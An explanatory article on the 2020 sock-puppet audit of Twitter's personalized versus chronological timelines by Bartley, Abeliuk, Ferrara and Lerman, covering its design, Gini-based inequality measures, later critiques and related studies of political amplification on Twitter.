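# The 2021 sock-puppet audit of Twitter's timeline by Bartley, Abeliuk, Ferrara and Lerman

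## Twitter's two timelines and how outsiders studied them before 2020

Twitter, renamed X in 2023, has offered two versions of its main feed, the Home timeline. The chronological timeline shows tweets from the accounts a user follows, which network researchers call the user's friends, with the newest first. In the personalized timeline, later named "For You", an algorithm selects and orders tweets, largely by predicting which ones the user will engage with. By spring 2020 the personalized timeline had been the default for four years, and people outside the company had little evidence of what it did. That spring, Nathan Bartley, Andrés Abeliuk, Emilio Ferrara and Kristina Lerman ran eight automated accounts to compare the two timelines. They published the results in 2021 as "Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter".

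### From newest first to most relevant first

Twitter's chronological timeline gathered every tweet that a user's friends had posted since the user's last visit and listed them newest first, according to a 2017 engineering post by the company. It also included friends' retweets, so an old tweet could return to the top when a friend retweeted it. Zhuang, Thiagarajan and Sweeney (2019) wrote in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow* that Twitter changed this system because users followed hundreds or even thousands of accounts and missed some of the tweets that mattered most to them.

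In February 2016, Twitter's blog post *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow* announced a setting that put the tweets "you're most likely to care about" at the top of the feed. Users had to switch it on at first, but it became the default in mid-March. Longtime users had protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, but few of them opted out. Morris (2016) reported an opt-out rate in the "low single digits" in *Twitter’s Feed is No Longer Live*, and Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017) later put it below 2 percent.

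Ranking added a step between gathering the tweets and showing them. A statistical model scored each tweet for how interesting and engaging it would be to that user, and the highest-scoring tweets went to the top. In the early version, according to Slate, these top tweets still ran in order of time. A returning user might see one that was 15 minutes old, then one from an hour ago, and a little further down the feed would revert to the ordinary newest-first list. A separate box, "In case you missed it", appeared after longer absences and ordered its few tweets by score.

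The model used thousands of features. Zhuang and colleagues, who worked on the system at Twitter, named some of them, such as how recent the tweet was, how many likes and retweets it had, and how often the user had interacted with its author. They defined relevance partly as the likelihood of engagement and partly as the likelihood that a tweet would encourage "healthy public conversation". Only measurement could show whether the model favoured popular tweets and familiar accounts. Rewarding likes and past interactions ought to have that effect, but the model also used recency, its weights were secret, and the engineers were trying to reduce repetition. Slate reported that in 2017 they were still struggling to keep the feed from showing the same people's tweets at every visit.

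Sources differ on when Twitter began adding out-of-network tweets (tweets from accounts the user does not follow) to the timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, most of them Twitter researchers, described them as part of the 2016 change. But the February 2016 announcement promised only tweets "from people you follow", and Twitter had already added out-of-network tweets by 2014. That year, Twitter's *The spirit of experimentation and the evolution of your home timeline* told users that tests had gone well and that such tweets were now part of the timeline. The Next Web's *Get used to tweets from people you don’t follow* (2014) reported that the company had rewritten its official definition of the Home timeline to match. A study comparing the personalized and chronological timelines therefore has to separate the effect of adding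 out-of-network tweets from the effect of reordering and dropping tweets from accounts the user follows.

In December 2018 Twitter made the two timelines easier to compare by adding a button to its iPhone app that let users switch between the latest tweets and the top ones (TechSpot, *Twitter relaunches reverse-chronological feed option on iOS*, 2018).

### Why the effect was hard to see

A user who compared the two feeds still learned very little about the algorithm, because each user received a different ranking and the ranking kept changing. "Our algorithm changes on an almost daily to weekly basis," Deepak Rao, the product manager for the Home timeline, told Slate. His team ran dozens of experiments a month. Twitter said that every measure of engagement had gone up since the launch, but declined to say by how much. It also deliberately made the boundary between recommended and ordinary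 tweets easy to miss, because recommended tweets had felt out of place to users when earlier designs set them apart.

Outsiders also cannot reconstruct old feeds because, as Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Auditing Algorithms*, feeds change silently and leave no record of what each person saw. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) added in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* that personalization makes it hard both to collect enough data and to generalize about users.

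The Slate article illustrates the problem. Its writer followed mostly liberal accounts but also some conservative pundits, and noticed that the conservatives almost never appeared among the promoted tweets. The algorithm may have ranked them lower because the writer rarely liked their tweets. They may also have posted less, posted at other hours, or drawn fewer likes from everyone. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the writer's account would have received without ranking.

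### Auditing from the outside

An external audit is a study that infers how an algorithm behaves from its outputs, without access to its code or the company's data. Metaxa and colleagues trace the method to field experiments on discrimination. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney later searched Google for more than 2,000 names and recorded the advertisements shown beside the results. Ads suggesting an arrest record were up to 25% more likely to appear for Black-sounding names. As is typical of audits, neither study required anyone's permission. Audits examine what a system puts out, whereas the A/B tests that companies routinely run examine how users react.

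Audits of recommendation feeds were rare before 2020. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) surveyed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. They found fewer than five a year before 2017 and more than 30 a year in 2023 and 2024. The first audits of recommendation systems appeared in 2017. Only 14 of the 176 audits examined Twitter. To study personalization, researchers have mostly used simulated users or volunteers, and occasionally a platform has run the experiment itself.

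Sock puppets, or simulated users, are automated accounts that researchers run to record what a platform shows them. *AutoLike* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a script likes, watches or searches for certain content so that the account acquires an interest, and the researchers then record what the platform shows it. The researcher controls whom the account follows, when it logs in and what it clicks, and can hold all of that constant while changing one thing, such as the choice of timeline. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), sock puppets provide a baseline by showing the algorithm's default tendencies without the influence of human activity.

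The lack of a human user is also the main weakness of sock-puppet audits. A ranking model that learns from behaviour gets little information from an account that only scrolls, and if the account does click, its clicks reflect the researcher's assumptions about users. Chan and colleagues identify realistic behaviour as the difficulty with such studies, and avoided it in their own audit of Reddit by choosing a feed that is the same for everyone. The platform also may not respond to the scripted behaviour as the researchers assume. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies of that app, and the data that TikTok held on the test accounts suggested that in some scenarios its recommender may not have used explicit actions at all. The replication took about nine person-months, and its results differed considerably from those of the original studies three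 years earlier, so sock-puppet findings should be reported with their dates.

Crowdsourced audits capture the real histories and habits that sock puppets lack. Volunteers install a tool that records their feeds or donate the data that a platform holds on them. *AutoLike* cites a study in which 347 TikTok users did this, which let the researchers see how often people press "like" and how much of each video they watch. It is hard to separate the algorithm's effect from the person's in such data, though, because a feed full of football may reflect the ranking, the accounts the volunteer follows, or years of clicking on football. People who donate their data may also differ from those who refuse. Some researchers partly address these problems by altering volunteers' feeds through a browser extension or by switching volunteers back and forth between conditions.

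A platform can assign its users to different feeds at random. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) calls this the strongest way to identify an effect, but notes that such experiments are rare and happen at the company's discretion. Urman and colleagues found three such experiments among their 176 studies. One was Twitter's, which used a random 1% of users whom the company had kept on the chronological timeline since 2016. Randomization on that scale balances out the differences between people that complicate volunteer studies, and the users are real. But as Huszár and colleagues acknowledged, people with a chronological feed still read what friends with ranked feeds chose to share, which probably makes the measured effect too small. Twitter had also used the results to improve its ranking during the experiment, so the algorithm being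 tested kept changing.

### Measuring how evenly a feed spreads attention

Once a researcher has a record of two feeds, the next step is to reduce each to a number. One property of interest is exposure inequality: how unevenly the tweets a user sees are spread over the accounts that could appear. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If a user has $n$ friends and friend $i$ supplies $x_i$ of the tweets in the feed, then

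$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

The numerator adds up the differences in tweet count between all pairs of friends, counting each pair twice. The result is 0 when every friend supplies the same number of tweets, and it approaches 1 when one friend out of very many supplies them all.

In an invented feed of 20 tweets from five friends, the denominator is 2 × 5 × 20 = 200. If the friends supply 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 tweets, the gaps between the ten pairs add up to 20. Each gap is counted twice, so G = 40/200 = 0.20. If the friends supply 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 tweets, the gaps add up to 50, and G = 100/200 = 0.50. In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (2022), Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues treated values below 0.3 as low and values of 0.6 or more as extremely high. By those cut-offs, which are a convention,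 the first feed would be fairly equal and the second moderately unequal.

The coefficient's maximum depends on the number of friends, so figures for users with very different numbers of friends are not quite comparable. With five friends the maximum is 0.80, reached when one of them supplies all 20 tweets. The coefficient also depends on whether friends who supply no tweets are counted. If the user of the first feed had a sixth friend who supplied none, G would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, although the user would see the same tweets.

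### Lerman and Hogg's experiment on order

Kristina Lerman, one of the four researchers behind the 2020 audit, had used the same measure several years earlier. She works at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and had studied voting on the social news site Digg and how limited attention constrains the spread of posts. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) examined how changing only the order of items affects their popularity.

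Lerman and Hogg recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 12 cents each to look through a list of 100 science stories and recommend the ones they found important. Each participant saw the list under one of five ordering rules. Participants could not see how many votes a story had already received, so vote counts could not influence their choices. Of the 4,007 people who accepted the task, 2,643 finished it. Lerman and Hogg then discarded everyone who had recommended more than 20 stories, reasoning that they were probably clicking without reading. This left 1,518 participants and 13,932 votes. They ran the two rules that depended on earlier votes twice, from the same starting point, to see whether the results would repeat.

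| Rule | Order of the stories | Participants | Inequality of votes (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | New random order for each person | 199 | Lowest; reflects differences in appeal alone |
| Activity | Most recently recommended first | 286 and 193 | Slightly above random |
| Popularity | Most recommended first | 174 and 228 | Large; above activity |
| Fixed | Same order for everyone | 217 | Large |
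| Reverse | The fixed order upside down | 221 | Large |

Position was the cause, because a story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. Under a fixed order, the same stories had that advantage with every participant and accumulated votes. The popularity rule had nearly the same result, because its order almost stopped changing after about 50 participants. The activity rule kept moving different stories to the top, which spread the advantage among them. The two runs of the popularity rule had the same Gini coefficient but different winning stories, which suggests that early luck played a large part in which stories won. Lerman and Hogg also tested the differences in Gini coefficient between the three rules that ignored earlier votes. For each pair of rules, they shuffled participants between conditions 100 times, and the real difference exceeded every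 shuffled one.

Most participants who saw stories ordered by popularity got at least 8 from the most appealing fifth in the first 20 places, while most of those under the activity rule got fewer. A site that wants visitors to see good material straight away therefore has a reason to accept some inequality.

Lerman and Hogg likened Twitter's stream at the time to their activity rule, because each retweet brought a tweet back to the top. The ranking that Twitter introduced two years later took popularity into account, among other things. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect more inequality from a ranked timeline than from a chronological one, but it does not establish this for Twitter. Its participants all voted on one shared list, and none of its rules took account of who was reading. It also measured inequality among stories, whereas the question about a Twitter feed is how attention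 divides among the accounts a person follows.

### The chronological timeline is a baseline

Lerman and Hogg could use random order as their control. Twitter has no random timeline, so the natural comparison is the chronological one, which favors people who tweet often even though no algorithm ranks it. Slate observed that the chronological feed "gave equal weight to every tweet", so a friend who posts twelve times a day takes up twelve times as much of the feed as one who posts once. The second invented feed above, with its 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 tweets and its Gini of 0.50, could be a chronological one in which a single friend tweets a lot.

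Timing also affects which tweets a reader sees. The Slate writer recalled that before 2016, Donald Trump's tweets appeared in the feed only if Trump had posted while the writer was online or shortly before. Readers are therefore more likely to see tweets from friends who keep the same hours than from friends on another continent who post overnight, whatever the tweets say.

Personalization could therefore raise or lower inequality. A ranking that limited the talkative friend to six tweets and gave the other places to quieter friends would lower the coefficient, while one that favoured a few popular accounts would raise it. A study that finds the personalized timeline more unequal is comparing it with a feed that already rewards frequent posting, and the result does not show which of the two is closer to what the user would have chosen.

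## The 2020 audit: design, findings and limits

In *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues (2021) presented a general method for auditing social media systems whose workings are secret, and tested it on Twitter's timeline. They concluded that ranking changed the age and popularity of the tweets in a feed and divided the feed less evenly among the user's friends. Their evidence came from eight accounts that ran for about three weeks.

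### How the eight accounts worked

The researchers set up the sock puppets in four pairs, with one account in each pair using the personalized timeline and the other using the chronological one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), who re-examined the audit in *Auditing the audits*, report that each account followed 55 to 59 friends, drawn at random from a curated list of popular pro-science and anti-science accounts related to COVID-19. They also report that the puppets logged in six times a day during spring 2020 and took no action on the tweets they saw.

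According to Bartley's summary, on a personal website under the same title as the paper, all eight accounts logged in at around the same time and scrolled, occasionally stopping on a tweet for a few seconds. They recorded which tweets appeared and who had written them.

Pairing the accounts rules out several explanations that Slate's writer could not. Two feeds captured at the same moment are subject to the same news and time of day. If the two accounts also follow comparable friends, a consistent difference between their feeds probably comes from the timeline.

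The puppets gave the ranking no likes or replies to learn from, so the audit came close to measuring how the algorithm treats a new, passive user. If a few friends dominated a puppet's feed, the account's own likes could not have been the reason.

Sources differ on how many tweets each session collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti quote "at least 15 tweets", while Bartley gives about 30. Both can be right, since a script with a minimum of 15 may well collect 30. In their discussion, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also attribute 50-tweet sessions to the audit, but they have swapped it with the other sock-puppet audit of that spring, *More Accounts, Fewer Links* by Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), which they had earlier described as using 50-tweet sessions.

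Six log-ins a day for three weeks come to about 126 sessions per account, or about 1,000 across the eight accounts. At 15 to 30 tweets a session, the accounts would have seen roughly 15,000 to 30,000 tweets, counting repeats, half of them on each timeline.

### Older tweets, more likes and a less even feed

On average, tweets in the personalized timelines were older and had more likes than those in the chronological ones. The personalized timelines also made exposure to friends' tweets more unequal, so that fewer friends took up more of the feed. The paper's abstract gives only the direction of these effects. Bartley's summary calls the differences significant but gives no sizes, and it mentions dimensions on which the two timelines did not differ without naming them.

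Later authors have emphasized different findings from the audit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, say it found "recency and popularity biases". "Recency" is easy to misread here, because the ranked feed favored older tweets. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) mentions only the inequality, which Bartley's summary omits.

Neither the abstract nor Bartley's summary reports any partisan amplification. They don't compare left with right, or pro-science friends with anti-science friends. Literature reviews often discuss the audit alongside studies of political content because it used similar methods on the same platform.

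The finding that the personalized timeline showed older tweets is true almost by definition, because a chronological feed shows the newest tweets available and almost any other selection from the same friends will be older. If 200 tweets are waiting and the user reads 30, the chronological timeline shows the 30 newest, and replacing even one of them with another of the 200 raises the average age. The result could still have been different, since a retweet can bring an old tweet to the top of the chronological timeline and a ranked feed can include new tweets from strangers. But an older personalized timeline was to be expected, so the size of the age difference is more informative than its existence.

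The inequality result does not follow from the definition in this way. A ranking that picked tweets at random from the past day would probably spread attention across friends at least as evenly as a chronological feed, because it could also show tweets from friends who post while the user is asleep. If the ranked feed spread attention less evenly than the chronological one, the algorithm must have ranked some friends higher, or the kind of tweet that some friends write.

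The apparent size of such an effect depends on the period used to calculate the Gini coefficient. An account has about 57 friends, so a session of 30 tweets leaves out at least 27 of them. Even if every tweet came from a different friend, the coefficient for that session would be 0.47. For a session of 15 tweets, it would be at least 0.74. Over three weeks, the same account could have a coefficient near zero if all its friends appeared about equally often. A Gini figure from an audit like this one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the session length and the period.

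### Popularity or age?

Older tweets have had more time to collect likes, so a feed of older tweets will tend to show tweets with more likes even if the ranking ignores popularity. Suppose every tweet gains 10 likes an hour. The typical tweet would then have 10 likes in a chronological feed where it is one hour old, and 50 in a ranked feed where it is five hours old.

Whether this problem affects the audit depends on when the researchers counted the likes, and the sources disagree on this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that the personalized timeline favored tweets with more likes and retweets "at the time of exposure", meaning when the puppet saw them. Bartley writes of tweets that "ultimately gathered more likes", which suggests a later count.

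If the counts were recorded at the moment of exposure, the tweets' age could explain some or even all of the difference. Users of the personalized timeline would still have seen tweets with higher counts, but that would be weak evidence that the algorithm chose those tweets for their popularity.

If the researchers counted likes days later, a head start of a few hours would hardly matter. But Twitter's ranking was presumably showing some of the same tweets to many other users, whose likes would be included in the final count. A tweet might therefore have become popular partly because the algorithm had promoted it.

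Neither the abstract, Bartley's summary, nor Bouchaud and Ramaciotti mention adjusting for the age of tweets. One way to do so would be to compare each tweet in the ranked feed with tweets of the same age that the ranking did not select. If the ranked tweets still had more likes at the moment of exposure, that would suggest that the ranking favored popularity itself or something correlated with it, such as the author's number of followers.

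The finding is still plausible because likes and retweets were among the inputs to Twitter's model, but the published summaries do not show how much of the difference would remain after correcting for age.

### Testing the audit's settings in a simulation

The puppets also differed from ordinary users in how many people they followed and how far they scrolled. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked how much these design choices affect an audit's results. They could not rerun Twitter's algorithm with different settings, so they built a substitute for it.

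Bouchaud and Ramaciotti started with Horus, a browser add-on that recorded volunteers' Twitter timelines and their reactions. By January 2024 it had captured more than 16.7 million tweet views, 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. They trained machine-learning models on these data to predict whether a user would like or retweet a particular tweet. The most useful inputs included the tweet's age and how closely its author resembled those whose tweets the user had recently liked or retweeted.

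They then simulated timelines for 6,363 real accounts sampled from a database of French political Twitter. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days in March 2023. At each log-in, the program gathered the tweets and retweets that the user's friends had posted in the previous 18 hours. It produced one feed with the newest first and another ranked by engagement score, the predicted probability of a like plus that of a retweet. It then cut both feeds to a realistic length. The volunteers' sessions had a median of 30 tweets, so Bartley's figure of about 30 for the 2020 audit is typical of real use, while 15 would be rather short.

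The number of friends was less realistic. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, and a third follow more than a thousand. The simulation shows how this affects the age of the tweets:

| Simulated setting | Median tweet age, chronological | Median tweet age, ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 friends | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours |
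| Realistic numbers of friends | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets, realistic numbers of friends | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets, realistic numbers of friends | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

Almost all of the change is in the chronological column. Someone who follows a thousand accounts has dozens of new tweets waiting at any moment, so a newest-first feed fills with tweets from the last hour. The ranked feed picks from the whole 18 hours regardless of how many accounts the user follows, so the gap in tweet age between the two feeds grows from about 2 hours for users with 10 to 100 friends to about 3.7 hours for a realistic population. The 2020 audit used puppets with 55 to 59 friends, so it probably underestimated how much older the tweets in a typical user's personalized timeline were than those in the chronological one.

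These figures also suggest how much tweet age could affect the number of likes. If tweets gained likes at a steady rate, the age gap alone would give the ranked feed 73% more likes per tweet for users with 10 to 100 friends, and nearly six times as many for users with realistic numbers of friends. Real tweets do not gain likes steadily, so these are rough estimates, but the effect of age is clearly too large to ignore.

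Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured author diversity with perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of authors in a feed. A feed that draws equally on 20 friends has a perplexity of 20, and the figure drops if a few of them dominate. Perplexity was 29.8% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one with realistic session lengths, and 40% lower with sessions of only 10 tweets. Short sessions therefore exaggerate the difference, because the ranking is most selective in the top few places.

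Having few friends has the opposite effect, so puppets with few friends would underestimate the disparity between the two timelines. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures show the ratio of ranked to chronological perplexity falling as the number of friends rises, with a rank correlation of −0.30. Since the ranked feed is already the less diverse of the two, a falling ratio means a widening gap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this correctly in their discussion, but in one sentence of their results they write that puppets with only a few friends may overestimate the disparity.

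In the simulation, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the Gini coefficient of what users saw with that of what their friends had posted, since friends do not all post equally often. In 50-tweet sessions, the coefficient for what users saw was 35.6% higher than for their friends' posts with the ranked feed and 30.7% higher with the chronological feed. Most of the extra inequality therefore arose without ranking, because a user who reads only 50 tweets misses many friends altogether.

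If friends' posting had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, for example, these percentages would raise it to about 0.78 in the chronological feed and 0.81 in the ranked one. The difference is small, but it is unlikely to be chance within the simulation, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's confidence intervals for the two percentages do not overlap. An increase in inequality on Twitter itself could have been just as small or much larger, and the direction of the change alone does not show which.

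The simulated numbers can't safely be applied to Twitter itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that they did not try to reproduce the company's algorithm. Their score weights likes and retweets equally and uses no other signals, whereas Twitter used many. Their feeds contain no out-of-network tweets, and on average the program had data for only two thirds of a user's friends. They also allowed each account to appear only once per feed, a stricter rule than Twitter's. This limits how much of a chronological session a friend who tweets often can fill, so it may make the chronological feed look more even than it was in practice.

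They compared their simulation with Twitter's internal experiment. The simulated ranking amplified politicians' tweets by 11.8% to 107.8% across political groups, while Huszár and colleagues had consistently reported amplification above 100%, and as high as 153.1%. The simulation is better evidence of which way an audit's settings push its results than of the size of any effect on Twitter.

### How far eight accounts can go

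The audit's small scale was typical of its time. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a much larger study of X, notes that earlier sock-puppet audits of the platform often used fewer than 10 accounts and collected limited numbers of tweets, which makes their results hard to generalize.

Even perfect agreement among four pairs is not very strong evidence. If the timelines had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and all four would agree by chance one time in eight. A test that used only the direction of each difference could therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. Tests that use the size of the differences, or that treat each tweet as a separate observation, can reach it, but tweets in the same feed are not independent. If one friend's tweet went viral that week, it could appear in several sessions and accounts.

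The choice of friends also limits the results. All of them came from a list of popular accounts related to COVID-19, in the first months of the pandemic. An ordinary user might follow a few celebrities, some colleagues and a cousin with 40 followers. An algorithm that favors popular authors could favor them more in that mixture than among accounts that are all popular, so the audit may have understated the inequality that ordinary users experienced. But ordinary users also like and reply to tweets, and an algorithm that learned from this might have ranked the cousin's tweets higher.

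Out-of-network tweets are a further complication. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* points out that they have no chronological baseline, because the chronological timeline would never show users tweets from accounts they don't follow. They could also affect the inequality among friends. If strangers supplied 5 of the 30 tweets in a session, only 25 places would remain for friends, and more friends would have no tweets shown even if those places were divided as evenly as possible. In the earlier example of 57 friends with at most one tweet each, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.47 to 0.56. A comparison of friends' shares that ignores this effect could overstate favoritism among friends.

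The paper's abstract ends with the claim that algorithmic curation "systematically distorts the information people see". "Distorts" is a strong word for a difference from a chronological feed, which has its own bias toward frequent posters. Bartley later gave a more modest assessment, writing that the results "did not really reveal anything substantial" beyond the differences in the tweets' age and likes. Bartley also writes that, because of the study's limitations, the team thought the method was worth extending in scale and duration, which they later did with about 30 accounts.

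## What other studies found about popular and partisan accounts, 2020 to 2023

Like Bartley and colleagues, Bandy and Diakopoulos ran eight sock puppets on Twitter in spring 2020. They found that the personalized timeline spread its tweets over accounts more evenly than the chronological one did, while Bartley and colleagues' result on what looks like the same question points the other way. Other studies from these years used randomly behaving bots, volunteers and, in one case, Twitter's own data. They all describe Twitter as it was at the time, and those with data from 2023 cover the first months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

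### More accounts, fewer links

Bandy and Diakopoulos wanted puppets that resembled real American users on the left and the right. They began with the roughly 20 million accounts that followed members of Congress, drew 10,000 at random, and scored each public account by how many Democrats and Republicans it followed. A clustering algorithm then found four communities on each side whose members followed similar accounts. In each community they chose the user whose list of followed accounts overlapped most with the other members' lists, and built a puppet that followed nearly all of the same accounts. The eight users they copied followed between about 60 and 690 accounts. The puppets never clicked on anything. Twice a day for a month, a script recorded the first 50 tweets in both timelines of every puppet.

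| Average over eight puppets | Chronological | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct accounts shown | 663 | 1,169 |
| Share of tweets from the ten most frequent accounts | 52% | 24% |
| Gini coefficient over the accounts shown | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Tweets with an external link | 51% | 18% |

The Gini coefficient fell for all eight puppets. (The paper's introduction gives the top-ten shares as 45% and 21%, but the direction is the same.)

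Much of the difference from the other audit is due to which accounts are counted. On average, 55% of the tweets in the personalized timelines came from accounts that the puppet did not follow. Bandy and Diakopoulos included these accounts in their coefficient, while Bartley and colleagues were concerned with inequality among friends. Both findings can be true of the same feed. Suppose a user has ten friends, and a chronological feed of 20 tweets contains 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 from eight of them and none from the other two. A personalized feed contains one tweet each from ten strangers, plus 4, 3, 2 and 1 from four friends. The number of accounts shown rises from 8 to 14, and the Gini coefficient over those accounts falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Over the ten friends, however, it rises from 0.48 to 0.70, because six of them, rather than two, have no tweets in the feed.

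Tweets from strangers explain only part of CNN's drop from 10% of one puppet's chronological timeline to 3% of its personalized one. Friends wrote between 35% and 53% of each puppet's personalized tweets, so CNN's share of the friends' tweets must have fallen too, to between 6% and 9%. In this case the ranking did reduce the share of a friend that tweeted often. Bartley and colleagues' puppets followed only popular accounts on one subject, and the ranking may have treated that mix of accounts differently.

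The drop in external links was also consistent across the puppets. Bandy and Diakopoulos suggest two explanations. People who follow a link may not come back to like the tweet, which would lower its score, or the model may have learned to keep users on the site. They could not tell which was right. Tweets about COVID-19 deaths also fell, from 5% of the timeline to 2%, while political tweets about the pandemic rose from 15% to 17%. The median political tweet had 247 retweets and the median tweet about deaths had 54, so a preference for tweets with more engagement could have produced this change.

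Bandy and Diakopoulos's evidence on partisan exposure is weaker. They labeled an account "bipartisan" if it was influential in communities on both sides or if it appeared to at least one left-leaning and one right-leaning puppet. These accounts supplied 31% of chronological tweets and 18% of personalized ones. Their share fell for seven of the eight puppets but rose from 5% to 9% for the most right-leaning one. Bandy and Diakopoulos call this a slight echo-chamber effect and say the differences between left and right seem to come mainly from the accounts the puppets followed.

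But the way accounts were labeled makes some of this effect almost automatic. An obscure account that the algorithm inserted into a single left-leaning feed counted as "niche left" whatever it tweeted about, and even BroadwayWorld, a theater site, was labeled that way. A timeline that adds hundreds of little-known accounts will therefore look more partisan by this measure even if those accounts aren't political. Links to news sites, which Bandy and Diakopoulos classified by the party registration of the people who shared them, generally showed no such effect.

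### Tests for a political tilt

In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020) tested the feed for political bias from July to December 2019. They released 15 bots that differed only in the first account each one followed, which was a news source on the left, center-left, center, center-right or right. The bots then liked, retweeted, followed and unfollowed at random, and could not distinguish liberal content from conservative. The researchers compared the political slant of the tweets in each bot's feed with the slant of everything posted by the accounts it followed.

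They found no strong or consistent bias, and neither of the two exceptions favored the right. The feeds of bots that started on the right were somewhat closer to the center than their friends' tweets when judged by hashtags, and the feeds of bots that started in the center leaned left when judged by links. What the bots saw depended far more on where they had started. Those that started on the right stayed there, and low-credibility sources supplied almost 15% of the links in their feeds, while those that started on the left drifted toward the center.

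Huszár and colleagues could ask the question on a different scale, because Twitter had kept a random 1% of users on the chronological timeline. That control group had nearly two million accounts active each day (11,617,373 users in all, according to The Conversation). They compared it with a sample of users on the personalized timeline that was four times as large. For a set of tweets $T$, such as everything that a party's legislators posted, they counted how many users in each group saw at least one of the tweets on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Leaving out a small correction for very low counts, the amplification is

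$$a(T) = \left(\frac{R_{\text{personalized}}(T)}{4\,R_{\text{chronological}}(T)} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where $R$ is the number of users reached, and the 4 corrects for the sizes of the groups. At 0% the tweets reach the same proportion of users on both timelines, and at 100% they reach twice the proportion on the personalized one.

From April to August 2020, Huszár and colleagues measured how much Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. In Canada, ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the United Kingdom, it increased Labour's reach by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%. The main party of the right had a statistically significant advantage over the main party of the left in every country except Germany. Being in government does not explain this advantage, since the Conservatives governed Britain but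 were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally had less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

The measure does not separate the effect of adding out-of-network tweets from the effect of reordering tweets. On the personalized timeline, a user could see a legislator's tweet just because a friend had liked it.

When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they found no significant association between party and amplification. A party can still have a large advantage as a group, because group amplification also depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Suppose two legislators each reach 100 users on the chronological timeline and, after correcting for group size, 200 on the personalized one, so each has an amplification of 100%. If their audiences never overlap, their combined reach goes from 200 to 400, which is also 100%.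 If they reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline but different people on the personalized one, their combined reach goes from 100 to 400, or 300%. The group figure is the relevant one for a claim about what voters saw of a party, but it is poor evidence that the algorithm scored individual conservatives more highly.

The evidence from news was less clear. Huszár and colleagues also measured the amplification of links to American news outlets, using two organizations' ratings of the outlets' bias. With one set of ratings, links to partisan-right outlets were amplified slightly more than links to partisan-left ones. With the other, links to partisan-left outlets were amplified noticeably less than the rest, and most of the remaining differences were small.

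### What an average over all users can hide

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti object that Huszár and colleagues averaged over everyone in a country, even though personalization is meant to treat people differently. This averaging can make a ranking that favors neither side seem to tilt to the right.

As an invented example, suppose the algorithm doubles how often users see politicians from their own side and halves how often they see politicians from the other side. The left's politicians start with 100 views, 50 from each side's users, and end with 100 + 25 = 125. The right's politicians also start with 100 views, but 80 come from their own supporters, so they end with 160 + 10 = 170. The same rule raises the right's views by 70% and the left's by 25% because a larger share of the right's views came from its own supporters to begin with.

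In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulated French timelines, engagement ranking raised views of far-right legislators' tweets by 69.6% across all users. The effects differed by users' politics. Far-left users, for instance, saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist legislators and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party. Although the ranking tended to favor like-minded politicians, far-left users also saw more of some far-right legislators, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to a shared hostility to elites.

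The objection concerns the cause of the advantage, not whether the Canadian Conservatives' reach grew more than the Liberals'. Because the demonstration comes from a simulation, it shows only that a preference for like-minded content could have produced the pattern on Twitter.

Data from real users support the objection in part. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) recorded the timelines of 463 volunteers, mostly in March 2023, using the same browser add-on that later supplied the simulation's training data. For the 51 far-left volunteers, Twitter amplified tweets from far-left friends by 21.8%. The 92 volunteers on the left and center-left saw 21.1% more from like-minded friends and 31.4% less from friends on the right. But the 33 center-right volunteers saw 23.8% less from like-minded friends and 88% more from friends further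 to the right. The sample had too few far-right volunteers to analyze. Depending on the volunteers' politics, far-right tweets were 1.9 to 4.2 times as common among out-of-network tweets as among tweets from friends. A preference for like-minded content would not explain this for volunteers on the left.

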